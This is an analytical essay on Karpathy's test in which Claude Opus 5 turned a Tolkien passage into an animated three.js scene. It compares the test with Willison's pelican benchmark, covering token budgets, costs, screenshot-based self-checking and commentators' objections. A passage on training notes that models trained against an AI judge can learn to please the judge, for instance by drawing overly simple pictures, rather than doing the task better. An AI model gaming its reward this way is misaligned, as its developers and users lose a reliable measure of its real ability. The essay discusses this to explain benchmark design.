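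His claim about the pelican test was modest, since "starting to leave the territory" means still being in it. He didn't write that the pelican had stopped separating frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, or that models had mastered it. The press made stronger claims. The headline of Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026) presented the departure as complete, and The Decoder summarised him as arguing that the test was close to maxed out. To support either claim, he would have needed pelicans from several models, but he had run one model on a different task. Willison had a better basis for the strong claim he made two weeks earlier, because he had been collecting pelicans for almost two years.

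The Decoder described the Middle-earth scene as a "vibe check" in August. Its article's summary attributes to Karpathy the view that the scene was more of a vibe check than a hard benchmark, but the article itself uses the phrase as the outlet's own description and also applies it to browser games that other people had made with Opus 5. Karpathy had used the phrase about Grok 3 in February 2025 and may well agree with it here, but his own verdict on the scene, as Benzinga quotes it, was "kind of janky but fun".

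Other details changed as the story spread. InternetUA says Karpathy asked for three JavaScript versions of the text, because somebody read the "three" in three.js as a number. The Turkish headline of Donanım Günlüğü's *Claude Opus 5, Yüzüklerin Efendisi’ni İki Saatte Oyuna Dönüştürdü* (2026) says that Opus turned the novel into a game in two hours. Karpathy had asked for a rendering of the story, and The Decoder describes a scene that people can play back and modify. None of these reports mentions anything for a player to do, which a game would need.

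### Which text Opus rendered

The reports all give the input as the novel's first paragraph, but they all rely on the same post, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The finished scene also gives some reason to doubt it.

The first paragraph of chapter one is a single sentence of 31 words, in which Bilbo Baggins of Bag End announces a party for his eleventy-first birthday and there is much talk in Hobbiton. Nobody disappears in it, though viewers of Karpathy's video described Bilbo disappearing as if by magic and then reappearing. The second paragraph mentions Bilbo's "remarkable disappearance and unexpected return", meaning the journey he had made sixty years earlier, which Tolkien told in *The Hobbit*.

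Perhaps Karpathy pasted more than one paragraph and described it loosely. The scene shows a disappearance and a return, which fits the second paragraph well. If so, Opus depicted the phrase literally, either by mistake or as a joke about how the neighbours saw it.

But Opus may also have added the disappearance from what it knew of the book. Later in the same chapter, Bilbo really does vanish, by slipping on a magic ring in front of his party guests. Viewers noticed a ring at the end of the animation, and the chapter's first two paragraphs don't mention one, so Opus must have got it from somewhere else, even if only from the novel's title.

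A third possibility is that Karpathy meant the prologue, which comes before chapter one. Its first paragraph is about hobbits in general and mentions Bilbo's journey and return, but it doesn't have him vanish either. Which text he meant matters for repeating the test and for judging the result. If Opus was given the second paragraph, a magically vanishing Bilbo is a misreading; otherwise, it is an embellishment.

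### From a sentence to a moving scene

Karpathy has not published a log of how Opus did the work, but most of the steps follow from the task. Those 31 words name a hobbit and his home without describing either, so the model has to supply the hill, the door, the windows and Bilbo's clothes. It then has to divide the story into shots and decide where the camera is, what moves and how long each shot lasts. The animation also has to match the timing of the audio, which came from ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. One viewer described the pictures as synchronised with a narration.

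Next, the model has to build the objects. Opus did this by procedural generation, running code to make shapes, textures and motion instead of loading finished art files. The toy example below, which isn't from Karpathy's code, makes a green hill with one round window.

```
// the hill: a ball of radius 7, half of it below ground
const hill = new THREE.Mesh(
  new THREE.SphereGeometry(7, 32, 16),
  new THREE.MeshStandardMaterial({ color: "green" })
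);
scene.add(hill);

// a round window on the hillside
const pane = new THREE.Mesh(
  new THREE.CircleGeometry(0.6, 24),
  new THREE.MeshStandardMaterial({ color: "gold" })
);
pane.position.set(2, 3, 6);
pane.lookAt(4, 6, 12);
scene.add(pane);
```

Computers draw 3D objects as polygons, usually triangles. The numbers 32 and 16 set how finely three.js divides the ball, and the library then calculates the 960 triangles. The model doesn't have to list them, which is one reason 5,500 lines can fill a whole landscape. A complete page would also need a camera and lights.

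Placing the objects is harder. In three.js, x increases to the right, y upwards (in SVG, y increases downwards) and z towards the viewer. The hill has a radius of 7 and its centre is at (0, 0, 0), so a point is on its surface only if x² + y² + z² = 49. The window at (2, 3, 6) is on the surface because 4 + 9 + 36 = 49. The lookAt line turns the window to face straight out from the slope.

The model might instead treat the hill like the front wall of an ordinary house and put every window at z = 7, because the hill comes closest to the viewer there. This window would then float at (2, 3, 7), one unit in front of the grass. The code would still run without an error, as with the misplaced bicycle frame.

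Viewers complained of the same fault in Karpathy's scene, where windows floated apart from the house. The cause may have been different, since no one seems to have traced it in the code. But Karpathy had this sort of mistake in mind when he said he was impressed that the scene worked at all. He said the model has to "place and orchestrate various polygon assets in (x,y,z) coordinates" and write the code that animates them.

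Animation means changing those numbers over time. The browser runs a piece of the program before it draws each frame, and that piece can move anything in the scene. Viewers liked some small fluttering cubes that might have been bees or butterflies. A single line would be enough to make one of them bob up and down, where t is the time in seconds:

```
bee.position.y = 2 + 0.3 * Math.sin(4 * t);
```

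The cube's height swings between 1.7 and 2.3, and it bobs about once every 1.6 seconds. Making Bilbo vanish is even easier, because every object in three.js has a setting that hides it. Making him walk is much harder, because his legs have to swing at a rate that matches his speed or his feet will slide over the ground, and his path has to follow the slope and avoid the fence.

### Checking by screenshot

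Opus could look at still pictures of its work, so it could run the program, take a screenshot, find a fault, change the code and try again. According to Donanım Günlüğü, it had to take screenshots one at a time from different points in the scene, and this slow checking left some faults in place. 新智元's *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026) compares the process to blind men feeling an elephant and reports that Opus botched the job several times.

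Karpathy thought the run exposed a general weakness in language models. They can't efficiently watch a video or play a game, so they have trouble checking work that involves motion. In InternetUA's translation of the end of his post, he lists multimodality (handling pictures, sound and video as well as text) and gameplay among the abilities that are still rather lacking.

Efficiency matters here because screenshots can use up the token budget. *The Making of THE ODYSSEY* describes a similar project, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 turned Homer's poem into a film made of text characters. That film lasts 90.5 seconds and has 2,172 frames, or 24 a second. If we assume that a screenshot uses 1,500 tokens, looking at every frame once would take about 3.3 million tokens, more than three times Karpathy's entire budget. The model would also have to look again after each round of changes.

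One screenshot a second would use far fewer tokens, about 135,000 for a film of that length, but would miss a lot. If Bilbo's leg passes through a gatepost for three tenths of a second, the screenshots have only about a three in ten chance of catching it. A still picture also can't show whether a movement is jerky. Games are harder to check, because what goes wrong depends on what the player does, and a model that needs several seconds to process a picture can't react in time to play at normal speed.

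Models can also find some faults with code instead of by looking. A short program could measure the distance from each window to the centre of the hill. The misplaced window in the toy example would be √62, or about 7.9, from the centre instead of 7. Another program could step through the animation and report whenever Bilbo and the gatepost occupy the same space. Somebody has to think of each check in advance, and there is no simple formula for a walk that looks silly, but checks like these would catch many of the coarser mistakes. In his posts, as reported, Karpathy doesn't mention whether Opus wrote any.

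Karpathy is probably right that faults in motion are harder for a model to catch, but the faults that viewers described most clearly are poor evidence for this. A window that floats in front of a hill would show up in a single screenshot taken from the side, although it could look normal from straight ahead. So Opus either never looked from a useful angle, looked and didn't notice, or noticed and didn't manage to fix it. Better video perception might not have helped with any of these, and it has little to do with how literally Opus took Bilbo's disappearance.

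### Stories to walk around in

Karpathy was most interested in the fact that nobody would have bothered to make the result by hand. A person could write 5,500 lines of code to illustrate one sentence of Tolkien, but few would think it worth the time. He wrote that language models have "all the stamina and patience in the world", so a project that wasn't worth doing before now takes people almost no effort.

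Karpathy had already expressed similar ideas in his reaction to Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quoted on 9 June 2026. He described working software that "comes out on a tap" and included "bespoke single-use apps" among the things people could now ask for. Karpathy found that he wanted more software as it became cheaper to make, and he connected this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use.

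In August he extended the idea from apps to stories. Someone could enter *The Lord of the Rings* as the hero, a minor character or an onlooker, instead of reading it or watching the films. He compared this to a temporary *Grand Theft Auto*, a game series in which players roam freely around a city, except that a model would create the world for one person on request.

The August run is a long way from that. Opus took two hours to make a short scene to watch, which is a long wait for something "on demand". At that rate, a hundred paragraphs would take 200 hours and up to $1,000, though the real figures would be lower because a model wouldn't need to rebuild Bag End for every paragraph and several models could work at once. But an open world also has to respond sensibly when a player does something the author never planned. A model would have to play the game to test that, so Karpathy's idea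 depends on models getting better at playing games, a weakness he described in the same post.

### Where a million tokens might have gone

Karpathy set an upper limit of one million tokens, which he valued at about $10. Some reports, including Donanım Günlüğü's, presented this limit as the actual cost. It is unclear from the published figures how much of the budget Opus used.

The final program accounts for only a small part of the million-token limit. If a line of code averages 12 tokens, which is an assumption, its 5,500 lines come to 66,000 tokens, or 6.6% of the limit. At Karpathy's price, that is about 66 cents' worth. At 20 tokens a line, the total would be 110,000 tokens, or 11%. These estimates cover only the code in the final version.

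Opus could have used the rest of the budget, or some part of it, on reasoning, screenshots, error messages, and code that it later replaced. It seems likely that most of the tokens went into checking and revising, since the run lasted two hours and included repeated screenshots, but only a log could confirm this. If they did, the test measured how well Opus corrects its own work at least as much as how well it writes a scene.

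It also isn't clear which tokens the million includes. A model that works in many steps rereads the earlier part of its conversation at each step, and AI companies usually charge much less for text the model has already processed. 新智元 reports that another Opus 5 project, a 3D game, used 690 million tokens and cost $423, or about 61 cents per million. Karpathy's figure is about 16 times higher per token. The game's total probably includes a lot of this cheaper rereading, which Karpathy's budget may leave out. If so, the two projects are much closer in size than a comparison of 690 million tokens with one million would suggest.

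Karpathy made the finished program public, but some details needed to repeat the run are missing. The reports paraphrase his request without giving the full prompt, and they don't identify the harness, the software around a model that lets it run code, take screenshots and try again. A harness that automatically moved the camera around the hill would probably have exposed the floating windows, while one that always took screenshots from the front could have hidden them. It's also unclear whether Opus arranged the ElevenLabs audio itself or Karpathy added it.

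*The Making of THE ODYSSEY* gives more detail on some of this. It identifies the harness as Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with a model, and describes the brief, which was to adapt the *Odyssey* in text characters and direct it like a real film. Kimi chose the scenes, camera moves and music. The account is promotional and not very careful, since it counts ten scenes in one place and twelve in another, but it gives readers a rough idea of what to set up to try the same thing.

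It is also not known whether Karpathy ran the task more than once. If he posted his only attempt, the scene is a fair sample of what Opus 5 could do in August, allowing for luck. If he posted his favorite of several, a typical result would be worse. The code doesn't show which he did, because it contains no record of discarded attempts.

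## What the Middle-earth test keeps from the pelican test and what it changes

Karpathy's test has the same basic form as Willison's. A person types a short request, a model writes code that draws a picture, and the person judges the result by eye. Both tests leave nearly every visual decision to the model, down to the colour of the bicycle or Bilbo's door.

The tests differ in what the model has to make, how it works and how many resources it may use. The pelican times and costs in the table come from two of Willison's runs in autumn 2026: a cheap one with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at low effort and an expensive one with Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort.

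| | Pelican on a bicycle | Middle-earth scene |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A bird and a vehicle, both named | A passage that the model has to interpret |
| Result | A still SVG drawing | An animated 3D scene with audio |
| Way of working | One reply, written without seeing the picture | Repeated coding, screenshots and corrections |
| Time | 10 seconds to 14 minutes | About two hours |
| Cost | 2 cents to $3.30 | Up to about $10 |
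| Limit set by the tester | Usually none, sometimes an effort level | One million tokens |
| Judge | A person, by eye | A person, by eye |
| Published runs | Well over a hundred since 2024 | One by Karpathy |

A still drawing shows the viewer everything at once, but in an animation the model also controls the camera, so it can leave out the back of a hill that appears only from the front. Karpathy published the program, so anyone can move the camera and look for missing parts. This makes the code better evidence than the video of how complete the scene is.

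Moving from a named object to a passage adds ways to fail, which makes success more impressive but failures harder to diagnose. A bad pelican may come from poor knowledge of pelicans or poor control of SVG. A bad Middle-earth scene could also come from misreading the text, careless checking, or running out of tokens.

The best reason to call Karpathy's task a successor is that its hours of revision require the long stretch of tool use that Willison found missing from his own test. Opus 5 shows how much the format can matter. *242 posts tagged “llm-release”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model's first drawing from the pelican prompt, on 24 July, had no bicycle wheels and that its second was better. About a week later, the same model built a 3D hobbit home for Karpathy. A screenshot would have exposed the missing wheels, but the pelican prompt doesn't give the model one.

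A model can revise its drawing within a single reply if it reasons for long enough. *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (Willison, 2026) includes a summary of Fable 5.1's reasoning, in which the model calculates that a beak starting at (484, 84) would overlap the bird's helmet and shrinks the helmet to fit. It later finds that the front fork bends backwards and moves a control point to correct it. The model did this from the coordinates, without seeing a picture. Opus 5 could also look at what it had made, which should catch mistakes that nobody would think to check for by calculation.

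### What a budget adds

A stated budget makes two comparisons possible. A tester can give several models $10 each and see which makes the best scene, or give one model $1, $10 and $100 and see what the extra money buys. Karpathy reported one model at one budget, so his result doesn't show whether Opus 5 could have produced much the same scene for $3, or whether a rival could have produced a better one for $10.

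*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested models as agents on long AI research and development tasks, shows why the comparisons are worth making. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. Someone who looked only at the scores would choose Opus and pay more than five times as much for a lead of 0.018.

The models' ranking can also change with the token limit. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four open-weight models maths and science questions under seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B led at 256 tokens, scoring 62.4% to the smaller GPT-OSS 20B's 48.6%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 94.9%, and Llama had fallen below second place.

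Part of this effect comes from models that run out of tokens before they answer, which the study counted as a wrong answer. On competition maths at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored highest across all the questions, but Qwen-3 32B scored highest on the ones that all four models had finished. So a limit can penalise a model that reasons at length, even if it would eventually have got the answer right. The study used short questions and fairly weak models, so its numbers won't apply to a two-hour project. But a model that planned too much in a Middle-earth run might still use up its million tokens before it animated anything.

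Models also differ in how much they gain from extra reasoning. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 general tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. From low to high, GPT-5.4 used 2.3 times as many output tokens and its score rose from 57.8% to 60.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 2.6 times as many and its score rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. GPT-5.4 led at every level, but its lead shrank from 25.5 points at low to 4.3 at high, so the gap a tester finds depends heavily on the level used.

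Anyone who repeats Karpathy's test also has to decide whether to fix the tokens or the money. Anthropic described Opus 5 as half the price of Fable 5, which cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That implies $5 and $25 for Opus 5. A million tokens would then cost $5 if they were all input and $25 if they were all output, so Karpathy's figure of about $10 fits a mix of three quarters input and one quarter output:

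```
0.75 × $5 + 0.25 × $25 = $3.75 + $6.25 = $10
```

At the same mix, a million tokens of Fable 5 would cost $20, and a million tokens of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna would cost 20 cents. A test that gives every model a million tokens would therefore cost 100 times as much to run on Fable as on Luna, while a test that gives every model $10 would let Luna use 50 million tokens and Fable only half a million. Both tests are reasonable, but they could easily have different winners.

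*APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests models on accounting work, capped spending at amounts from $1 to $50 per task. It converted each cap into tokens at the model's own prices, assuming that 90% would be input, and told the model how many tokens it had. Higher caps raised the scores, but models used on average only 64.7% of the $50 budget, so a cap is a poor estimate of what a run will cost.

Under any one cap, though, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, probably because hard tasks take more work and still go wrong more often. So nobody can tell from the number of tokens used in a single run, such as Karpathy's, whether a higher cap would help. To find out, the tester has to change the cap and run the task again.

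### Pelicans at several effort levels

Willison had started varying the reasoning level in the pelican test before Karpathy ran his scene. In June 2026, he posted a comment as simonw with Fable 5's pelicans at all five of its reasoning levels. The pelican at the low level took 1,929 output tokens and cost 9.67 cents, while the one at the maximum level took 14,430 and cost 72 cents.

On 1 September he did the same with Fable 5.1, which had the same prices. At low and medium effort, each pelican used about 2,000 output tokens, took about 23 seconds and cost 10 cents, and the model seemed to skip reasoning. At high effort, the pelican used 2,612 tokens and cost 13 cents, and Willison saw little difference in the drawing. Extra high effort used 36,767 tokens, took 7 minutes 51 seconds and cost $1.83. Maximum effort used 65,927 tokens, took 13 minutes 54 seconds and cost $3.30.

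Willison thought the maximum pelican was the best he had seen from any of Anthropic's models. Its legs were clearly on either side of the frame, its feet were on the pedals, and it had a blue hat and a basket with a fish in it. He still thought the pelicans from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, had more flair.

The names of the effort levels are a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use. Going from low to medium barely changed the number, while going from high to extra high multiplied it by 14. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 used more than four times as many tokens as Fable 5 had. Karpathy set his limit in advance, but a tester who chooses an effort level learns how many tokens the model used only after the run.

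More effort doesn't reliably produce a better drawing either. Meta's small model Muse Ember, released in November, has six effort levels, and Willison ran the pelican prompt at each. At the high level, the model failed to return a complete SVG, and the quality of the other five drawings didn't rise steadily with effort. He had only one output from each level, so luck could account for some of this. Mistral Large 4 drew a better pelican with reasoning on than with it off, but used fewer tokens (2,717 against 3,275).

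Some of the worst results came at the maximum reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used up its 128,000 tokens on reasoning, at a cost of $1.28, and produced no picture. One level down, it drew a good pelican in 41 seconds for 5.74 cents. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 failed in the same way, and Willison regards this as a bug. Even so, in a test with a hard limit, a model that doesn't manage its budget may produce nothing.

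Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, did benefit from extra effort. Its high-effort pelican used 5,311 output tokens and cost 3.99 cents. Its extra-high-effort pelican used 31,477 tokens and cost 23.61 cents, and Willison thought it could compete with Neon's pelicans. Neon is a more expensive model in the same family.

Willison's grids also let readers compare models at about the same cost. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low effort, for 9.55 cents, drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol did at any effort level. Astra cost about twice as much per token as Sol but used far fewer tokens. So the pelican test, which has no official budget, already had examples of both comparisons that a budget is supposed to make possible.

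Equal-cost comparisons go out of date when prices change. Gemini 4 Carbon's high-effort pelican cost 20.31 cents in November, but Google had scheduled the model's price to double on 1 December, when the same drawing would cost about 41 cents. If testers publish token counts along with dollar costs, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

### The price of repetition

Castillo's search for signs of training on the pelican prompt took 1,008 drawings and about $80, or roughly 8 cents a drawing. The same number of Middle-earth scenes would cost $10,080 and take 2,016 hours of model time if each used Karpathy's whole $10 budget and ran for two hours. That is 84 days of consecutive runs, but they could run in parallel, so the money is a bigger obstacle than the time.

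A much smaller experiment is affordable but wouldn't settle much. Running one passage three times on each of seven models would take 21 runs, 42 hours and $210. With only three runs per model, it would share the main weakness of Castillo's study. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would take four times as many, or 84 runs for $840. Testing whether a company had trained on Tolkien in particular would also require other passages for comparison. Running eight passages three times each on seven models would take 168 runs and cost $1,680.

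These are upper limits, since a model may stop before it has used its $10. Judging would add to the cost. Castillo used a cheap model to judge still images, but a person has to watch an animation. If each scene lasts a minute, watching all 1,008 once would take nearly 17 hours.

The pelican test became popular partly because one person could run it for a few cents on the day a model was released. The Middle-earth test loses that advantage, but its cost would be ordinary for professional testers. Castillo's full grid in Middle-earth scenes would cost $1,440 per model. Willison reproduced a chart from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that ranks models, showing that its whole set of tests cost $2,407 to run on Gemini 4 Argon and $13,129 on Fable 5.1.

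### Training for an open-ended task

In December 2025, Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* of his "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks". He thought most of the year's progress came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, the method behind its coding gains. A benchmark is almost always a set of such problems, he argued, so a company can use the same method on the benchmark.

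A company without the actual test questions can generate many similar problems and train on those until the model is very good at that kind of question but still uneven at everything else. Karpathy wrote that "training on the test set is a new art form" and asked what it would look like to crush every benchmark without reaching general intelligence.

A Middle-earth scene has no answer key, so this form of the argument applies only to the parts that a program can check, such as whether the windows touch the hill. Karpathy's own review gives a reason to doubt that the lack of an answer key stops companies from optimizing models for the other parts. He listed upvotes on LM Arena among the things that companies optimize for, and the people who vote on that website choose the better of two models' answers without an answer key.

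A company can also replace the voters with a program. *Reason-SVG* (2025) trained a model to draw with a reward that combined several scores, including one from software that predicts which pictures people will like. Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RULER*, went further and used another AI model as the judge. For each drawing request, a model first writes a list of six things to look for, such as whether the subject is recognisable and whether the composition works. The judge looks at the finished picture and gives each item a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted average, where w is an item's importance:

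```
reward = (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + w6·s6) / (w1 + w2 + ... + w6)
```

During training, the model makes several drawings for the same request, and the training compares each drawing's reward with the group's average. If four drawings get 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.5, so the training makes drawings like the last one more likely and drawings like the first one less likely. The judge only has to tell better attempts from worse ones, which it can do for an open-ended task too, so nobody has to know what a perfect drawing would look like.

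The method raised a small Qwen model's score for illustrations from 0.432 to 0.693, about level with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at 0.686. A different judge from OpenAI gave these scores. In 150 blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model's drawing 122 times and the original model's 14 times, with 14 ties. Training like this could explain some of the upsets in Willison's rankings.

Training against a judge also has a weakness that Karpathy thought checkable answers avoid, because the model can learn to please the judge without doing the task better. Ran and colleagues warn that simpler automatic scores encourage this. *GVR-Coder* (2026) trained a model to draw diagrams with a reward that started at 1 and dropped by 1/6 for every visible fault. This could encourage the model to draw overly simple pictures, which have less to get wrong, so a second reward was added for using about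 as many shapes as a reference drawing. With only the first reward, a bare green hill would score higher than Karpathy's scene with floating windows, because it has no windows to misplace.

Extending this kind of training from drawings to animated scenes would require many long runs and a judge that can follow motion. Such a judge may be available soon. In November 2026 Google released Gemini Decision 1, a model that accepts video, answers yes-or-no questions and scores material against a rubric. Willison gave it a video of a stomping robot, and it estimated a 92% chance that the video contained a robot and a 5% chance that it contained a dragon. Deciding whether a hobbit's walk looks right is much harder than recognizing a robot.

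Reinforcement learning on the Middle-earth test would be expensive, but a frontier company could afford it. *GVR-Coder* used 8,000 difficult examples for its reinforcement learning. One Middle-earth run for each would cost $80,000 at Karpathy's price, and comparing several attempts per example would multiply that. Training on scenes of a few seconds would save most of the money. Individuals already do similar training on a smaller scale. Willison mentions Surya Narreddi, who used reinforcement learning to get a Qwen model to paint watercolour-style pictures in JavaScript.

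A tester could choose a new passage for every comparison, but this has the same limit as Willison's secret animals and vehicles. It would stop a company from gaining an advantage by training only on Tolkien's opening, but not from gaining one by training its model to turn fiction into 3D scenes in general.

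## How commentators judged it as a benchmark

Most of the public argument about Karpathy's test took place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Enterprise DNA, a training company, counted 188 points and 150 comments there on 2 August. Many commenters thought the scene was ugly, the test was badly designed, or both. Enterprise DNA's blog post called the scene something "you could actually ship". It made the discussion sound much friendlier than it was, describing most of the commenters as engineers who could see how far the scene went beyond the usual benchmarks.

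The comments can't show what programmers in general think of the test, because people who comment tend to feel strongly and some post many times. Very few commenters reported running anything like it themselves. But some offered facts that anyone can check, such as what Tolkien wrote about hobbit houses, so it doesn't matter who posted them.

The press mostly described the scene. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt to game AI from rough color blocks*, an article about games and simulations people made from short prompts, came closest to judging such tests in general. It called the prompts a rough first gauge, since anyone can repeat them and judge the result on screen without knowing how to program. But it said they weren't a methodical benchmark, because they lack standard tasks, a rating scale and control over how many attempts each model gets. Karpathy's test also lacks all three.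 A tester could standardize the tasks and the number of attempts by writing them down, but a rating scale would require people to agree on what makes a good scene.

Willison had more reason to respond than anyone, but he doesn't seem to have done so on his blog, where his posts about pelicans up to late November don't mention the Middle-earth scene. By then he had moved in the same direction, testing new models on a three.js animation of his own that he called "my most recent benchmark prompt".

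A year earlier, in August 2025, simonw had also defended a similar test, a one-sentence request for a Space Invaders game. He explained that he used it mainly to see whether a model could write a moderately complex web page that ran without errors, and agreed that there were more informative and robust ways to test a model. Another user replied that it was a beginner's exercise that did nothing except bring readers to simonw's blog. Much of the argument over Karpathy's scene repeated this exchange at greater length.

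### Room to get better

Most of the test's defenders agreed that the scene was bad. They thought a new benchmark should start with awful results, because a test that models already pass leaves them no room to improve. On this view, the floating windows count in the test's favour. Most models drew junk on the pelican test too in October 2024.

To help people choose between models, the test needs failures that become rarer as models improve. If every model produced the same floating windows, the test would be as useless for this as one they all passed. One commenter remembered earlier models making 3D scenes with objects piled up at a single point, mashed together, or attached to the wrong parent. In three.js, an object moves with its parent, so if a model attached Bilbo's hat to the hill, the hat would stay behind when he walked away. According to the commenter, smarter models had stopped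 making these mistakes. This is the right kind of evidence, although it is one person's memory and not a measurement.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives another reason to expect differences between models. It had models control simulated robots and simpler devices. On two of the simpler problems, balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers, different models' first attempts were about equally good on average, although many of Claude Mythos Preview's first attempts at the pendulum were already solid. Newer models did better than older ones on later attempts, after they had seen what went wrong. If scene-building works the same way, a test with two hours of revision should separate models that look alike when drawing a pelican in one attempt.

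### Does a scene show spatial understanding?

The more ambitious argument for the test is that it shows what a model understands about the physical world. Tolkien's opening is short and ambiguous, so the model needs a great deal of knowledge that isn't in the text to turn it into a scene. It has to know that a path leads to the door, that a gate belongs where the path crosses the fence, and that a person walking behind a tree should disappear from view.

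One sceptic asked why this should count as a special kind of reasoning, since the model writes its code one token at a time whether it is putting a bush beside a rock or a number in a list. Another commenter replied by asking which of two objects, one at (4, 5, −8) and one at (6, 4, 3), is in front of the other for a viewer standing at (−2, 3, 5) and looking in the direction (2, 1, −1).

To solve it, subtract your own position from each object's position, multiply the result by the viewing direction coordinate by coordinate, and add up:

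```
first object:   (4, 5, -8) - (-2, 3, 5) = (6, 2, -13)
                6×2 + 2×1 + (-13)×(-1) = 27

second object:  (6, 4, 3) - (-2, 3, 5) = (8, 1, -2)
                8×2 + 1×1 + (-2)×(-1) = 19
```

Dividing by the length of the viewing direction, √6 or about 2.45, puts the first object 11.0 units ahead and the second 7.8, so the second is nearer. But they are about 51 degrees apart from where you stand, so neither would hide the other unless it was enormous. The commenter admitted that the question doesn't give the objects' sizes or the width of the view, but argued that a scene requires hundreds of decisions like this one and that the model can't leave them all to three.js.

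The sceptic answered that people would struggle with the puzzle too, and that nobody designs a game this way, because designers place things in relation to each other and let the software track the coordinates. The sceptic seems right about the arithmetic. A model with a code tool can solve the puzzle in a few lines, so a correct answer would prove very little. But somebody still has to choose the relations, and the software won't correct a gate placed in the middle of the lawn, so those choices are better evidence of everyday knowledge than the coordinates are.

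A pinball table tests such choices more strictly than a hobbit's garden does, because anyone can check the table by playing it, while a garden can look convincing even with a badly placed gate. One commenter found that most frontier models couldn't make a playable pinball game from a simple prompt. They included all the right parts but put a wall across the launch chute, made the flippers turn the wrong way, or left a hole that the ball fell into before it reached the flippers. Opus 5, working in a harness, was the first model the commenter had seen succeed from a single request.

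The robotics tests are relevant to the claim about the physical world, but only indirectly. In eleven of the tasks, models steered a four-legged robot by setting its speed and turns, while a pretrained program moved its legs and a camera sent back pictures. In one task the model explored an arena and then answered questions about its layout from memory. In another it followed coloured markers to a goal and had to find its way back after the markers vanished. Claude Mythos Preview had the best overall score, 54 out of 100. Berman and colleagues found that models still failed at tasks that required a stable memory of a space, knowledge of their own position in it, or a long plan carried out without feedback.

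Anthropic released Opus 5 two weeks after publishing these results, so they don't include the model Karpathy used. The tasks also differ, because a robot's controller has to work out from pictures where things are, while a model that builds a scene decides where to put them and can look up their positions in its own code. The low robotics scores are therefore no reason to dismiss the hobbit hill as luck, but the scene also isn't evidence that Opus 5 could find its way around a real hill.

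The skills overlap when a model checks its work, because it has to tell from a screenshot where things are. But even within the robotics tests, one spatial skill could improve while another got worse. Opus 4.7 was 24 points better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting a turn that had fallen short, but it scored 3% at getting around walls it couldn't see, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. A model could easily improve at building scenes without improving at every one of these tasks.

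### The pelicans still have problems

Several commenters saw no need for a new test because models still couldn't draw a pelican on a bicycle properly. They complained of pelicans with two beaks, or with both legs on the same side of the bicycle. One thought years of AI output had taught people to expect more speed and volume but less quality, so they now declared the problem solved when they saw a wobbly pelican. Castillo's recent study made their case easier to argue. It was the lead story in a newsletter of 3 August (nezhar (2026), in *August 2026.1*), and one commenter went through the study's drawings and listed missing frame tubes and bicycles that couldn't steer.

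Others replied that Willison had meant the test for comparing models, which doesn't require any of them to pass. They said it was obvious in 2024 which model had drawn the better pelican, but now the pelicans look much alike and people argue about matters of taste.

One commenter blamed the prompt. It doesn't specify how detailed the drawing should be, or how far the model may reshape a pelican to fit a bicycle designed for people, so beyond a certain quality nobody can say what a better answer would be. Another commenter was confident that a professional illustrator, given the same request, would produce a plainly better drawing than any current model. That is probably true, but even if better drawings are possible, the most capable models won't necessarily be the ones that produce them.

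This objection applies to retiring the pelican test, not to building Bag End, because someone who can spend ten dollars and two hours on a scene can also spend a few cents on a pelican.

### Everyone has seen Bag End

Critics' most damaging objection was that Karpathy's choice of book gives the task something like a correct answer, which is to copy the films. Illustrators, film-makers and fans have spent decades working out what Bag End looks like, whereas Willison asked for something he thought nobody had drawn in SVG.

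Critics pointed out that the hobbit home in the scene reminded viewers of the one in Peter Jackson's films, and that a ring appeared at the end although the passage doesn't mention one. One critic concluded that Karpathy could have left out the text and just asked for pictures to go with the opening of *The Lord of the Rings*.

The ring is in Tolkien's text as well as in the films, so it is not evidence that Opus copied any pictures. The house is harder to judge. One commenter found that the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't describe the outside of Bag End, but *The Hobbit* gives it a perfectly round door and round windows in the side of a hill. The prologue to *The Lord of the Rings* also mentions that some old hobbit houses imitated holes and had turf roofs and bulging walls, though the commenter thought it contained no source for the grassy dome. A model trained on Tolkien's text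 but not on images from the films could have produced much the same house.

To show that Opus copied the films, a viewer would need to find a detail that Jackson's designers invented, such as the particular oak tree on top of their Bag End. The commenters who noticed the resemblance didn't list any such details.

Copying would also take some skill. One commenter wondered how a model could get from its memory of a film to coordinates for a 3D model. A film frame is flat, and the code has to specify how far back the door is and what the hill looks like from behind. Opus had to work that out unless it had learned from somebody's existing three.js hobbit hole, which nobody seems to have checked. So familiarity probably helped Opus a lot with imagining the place, but not with building it. As Karpathy ran it, the test measures how well a model constructs a scene more than how well it interprets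 a text.

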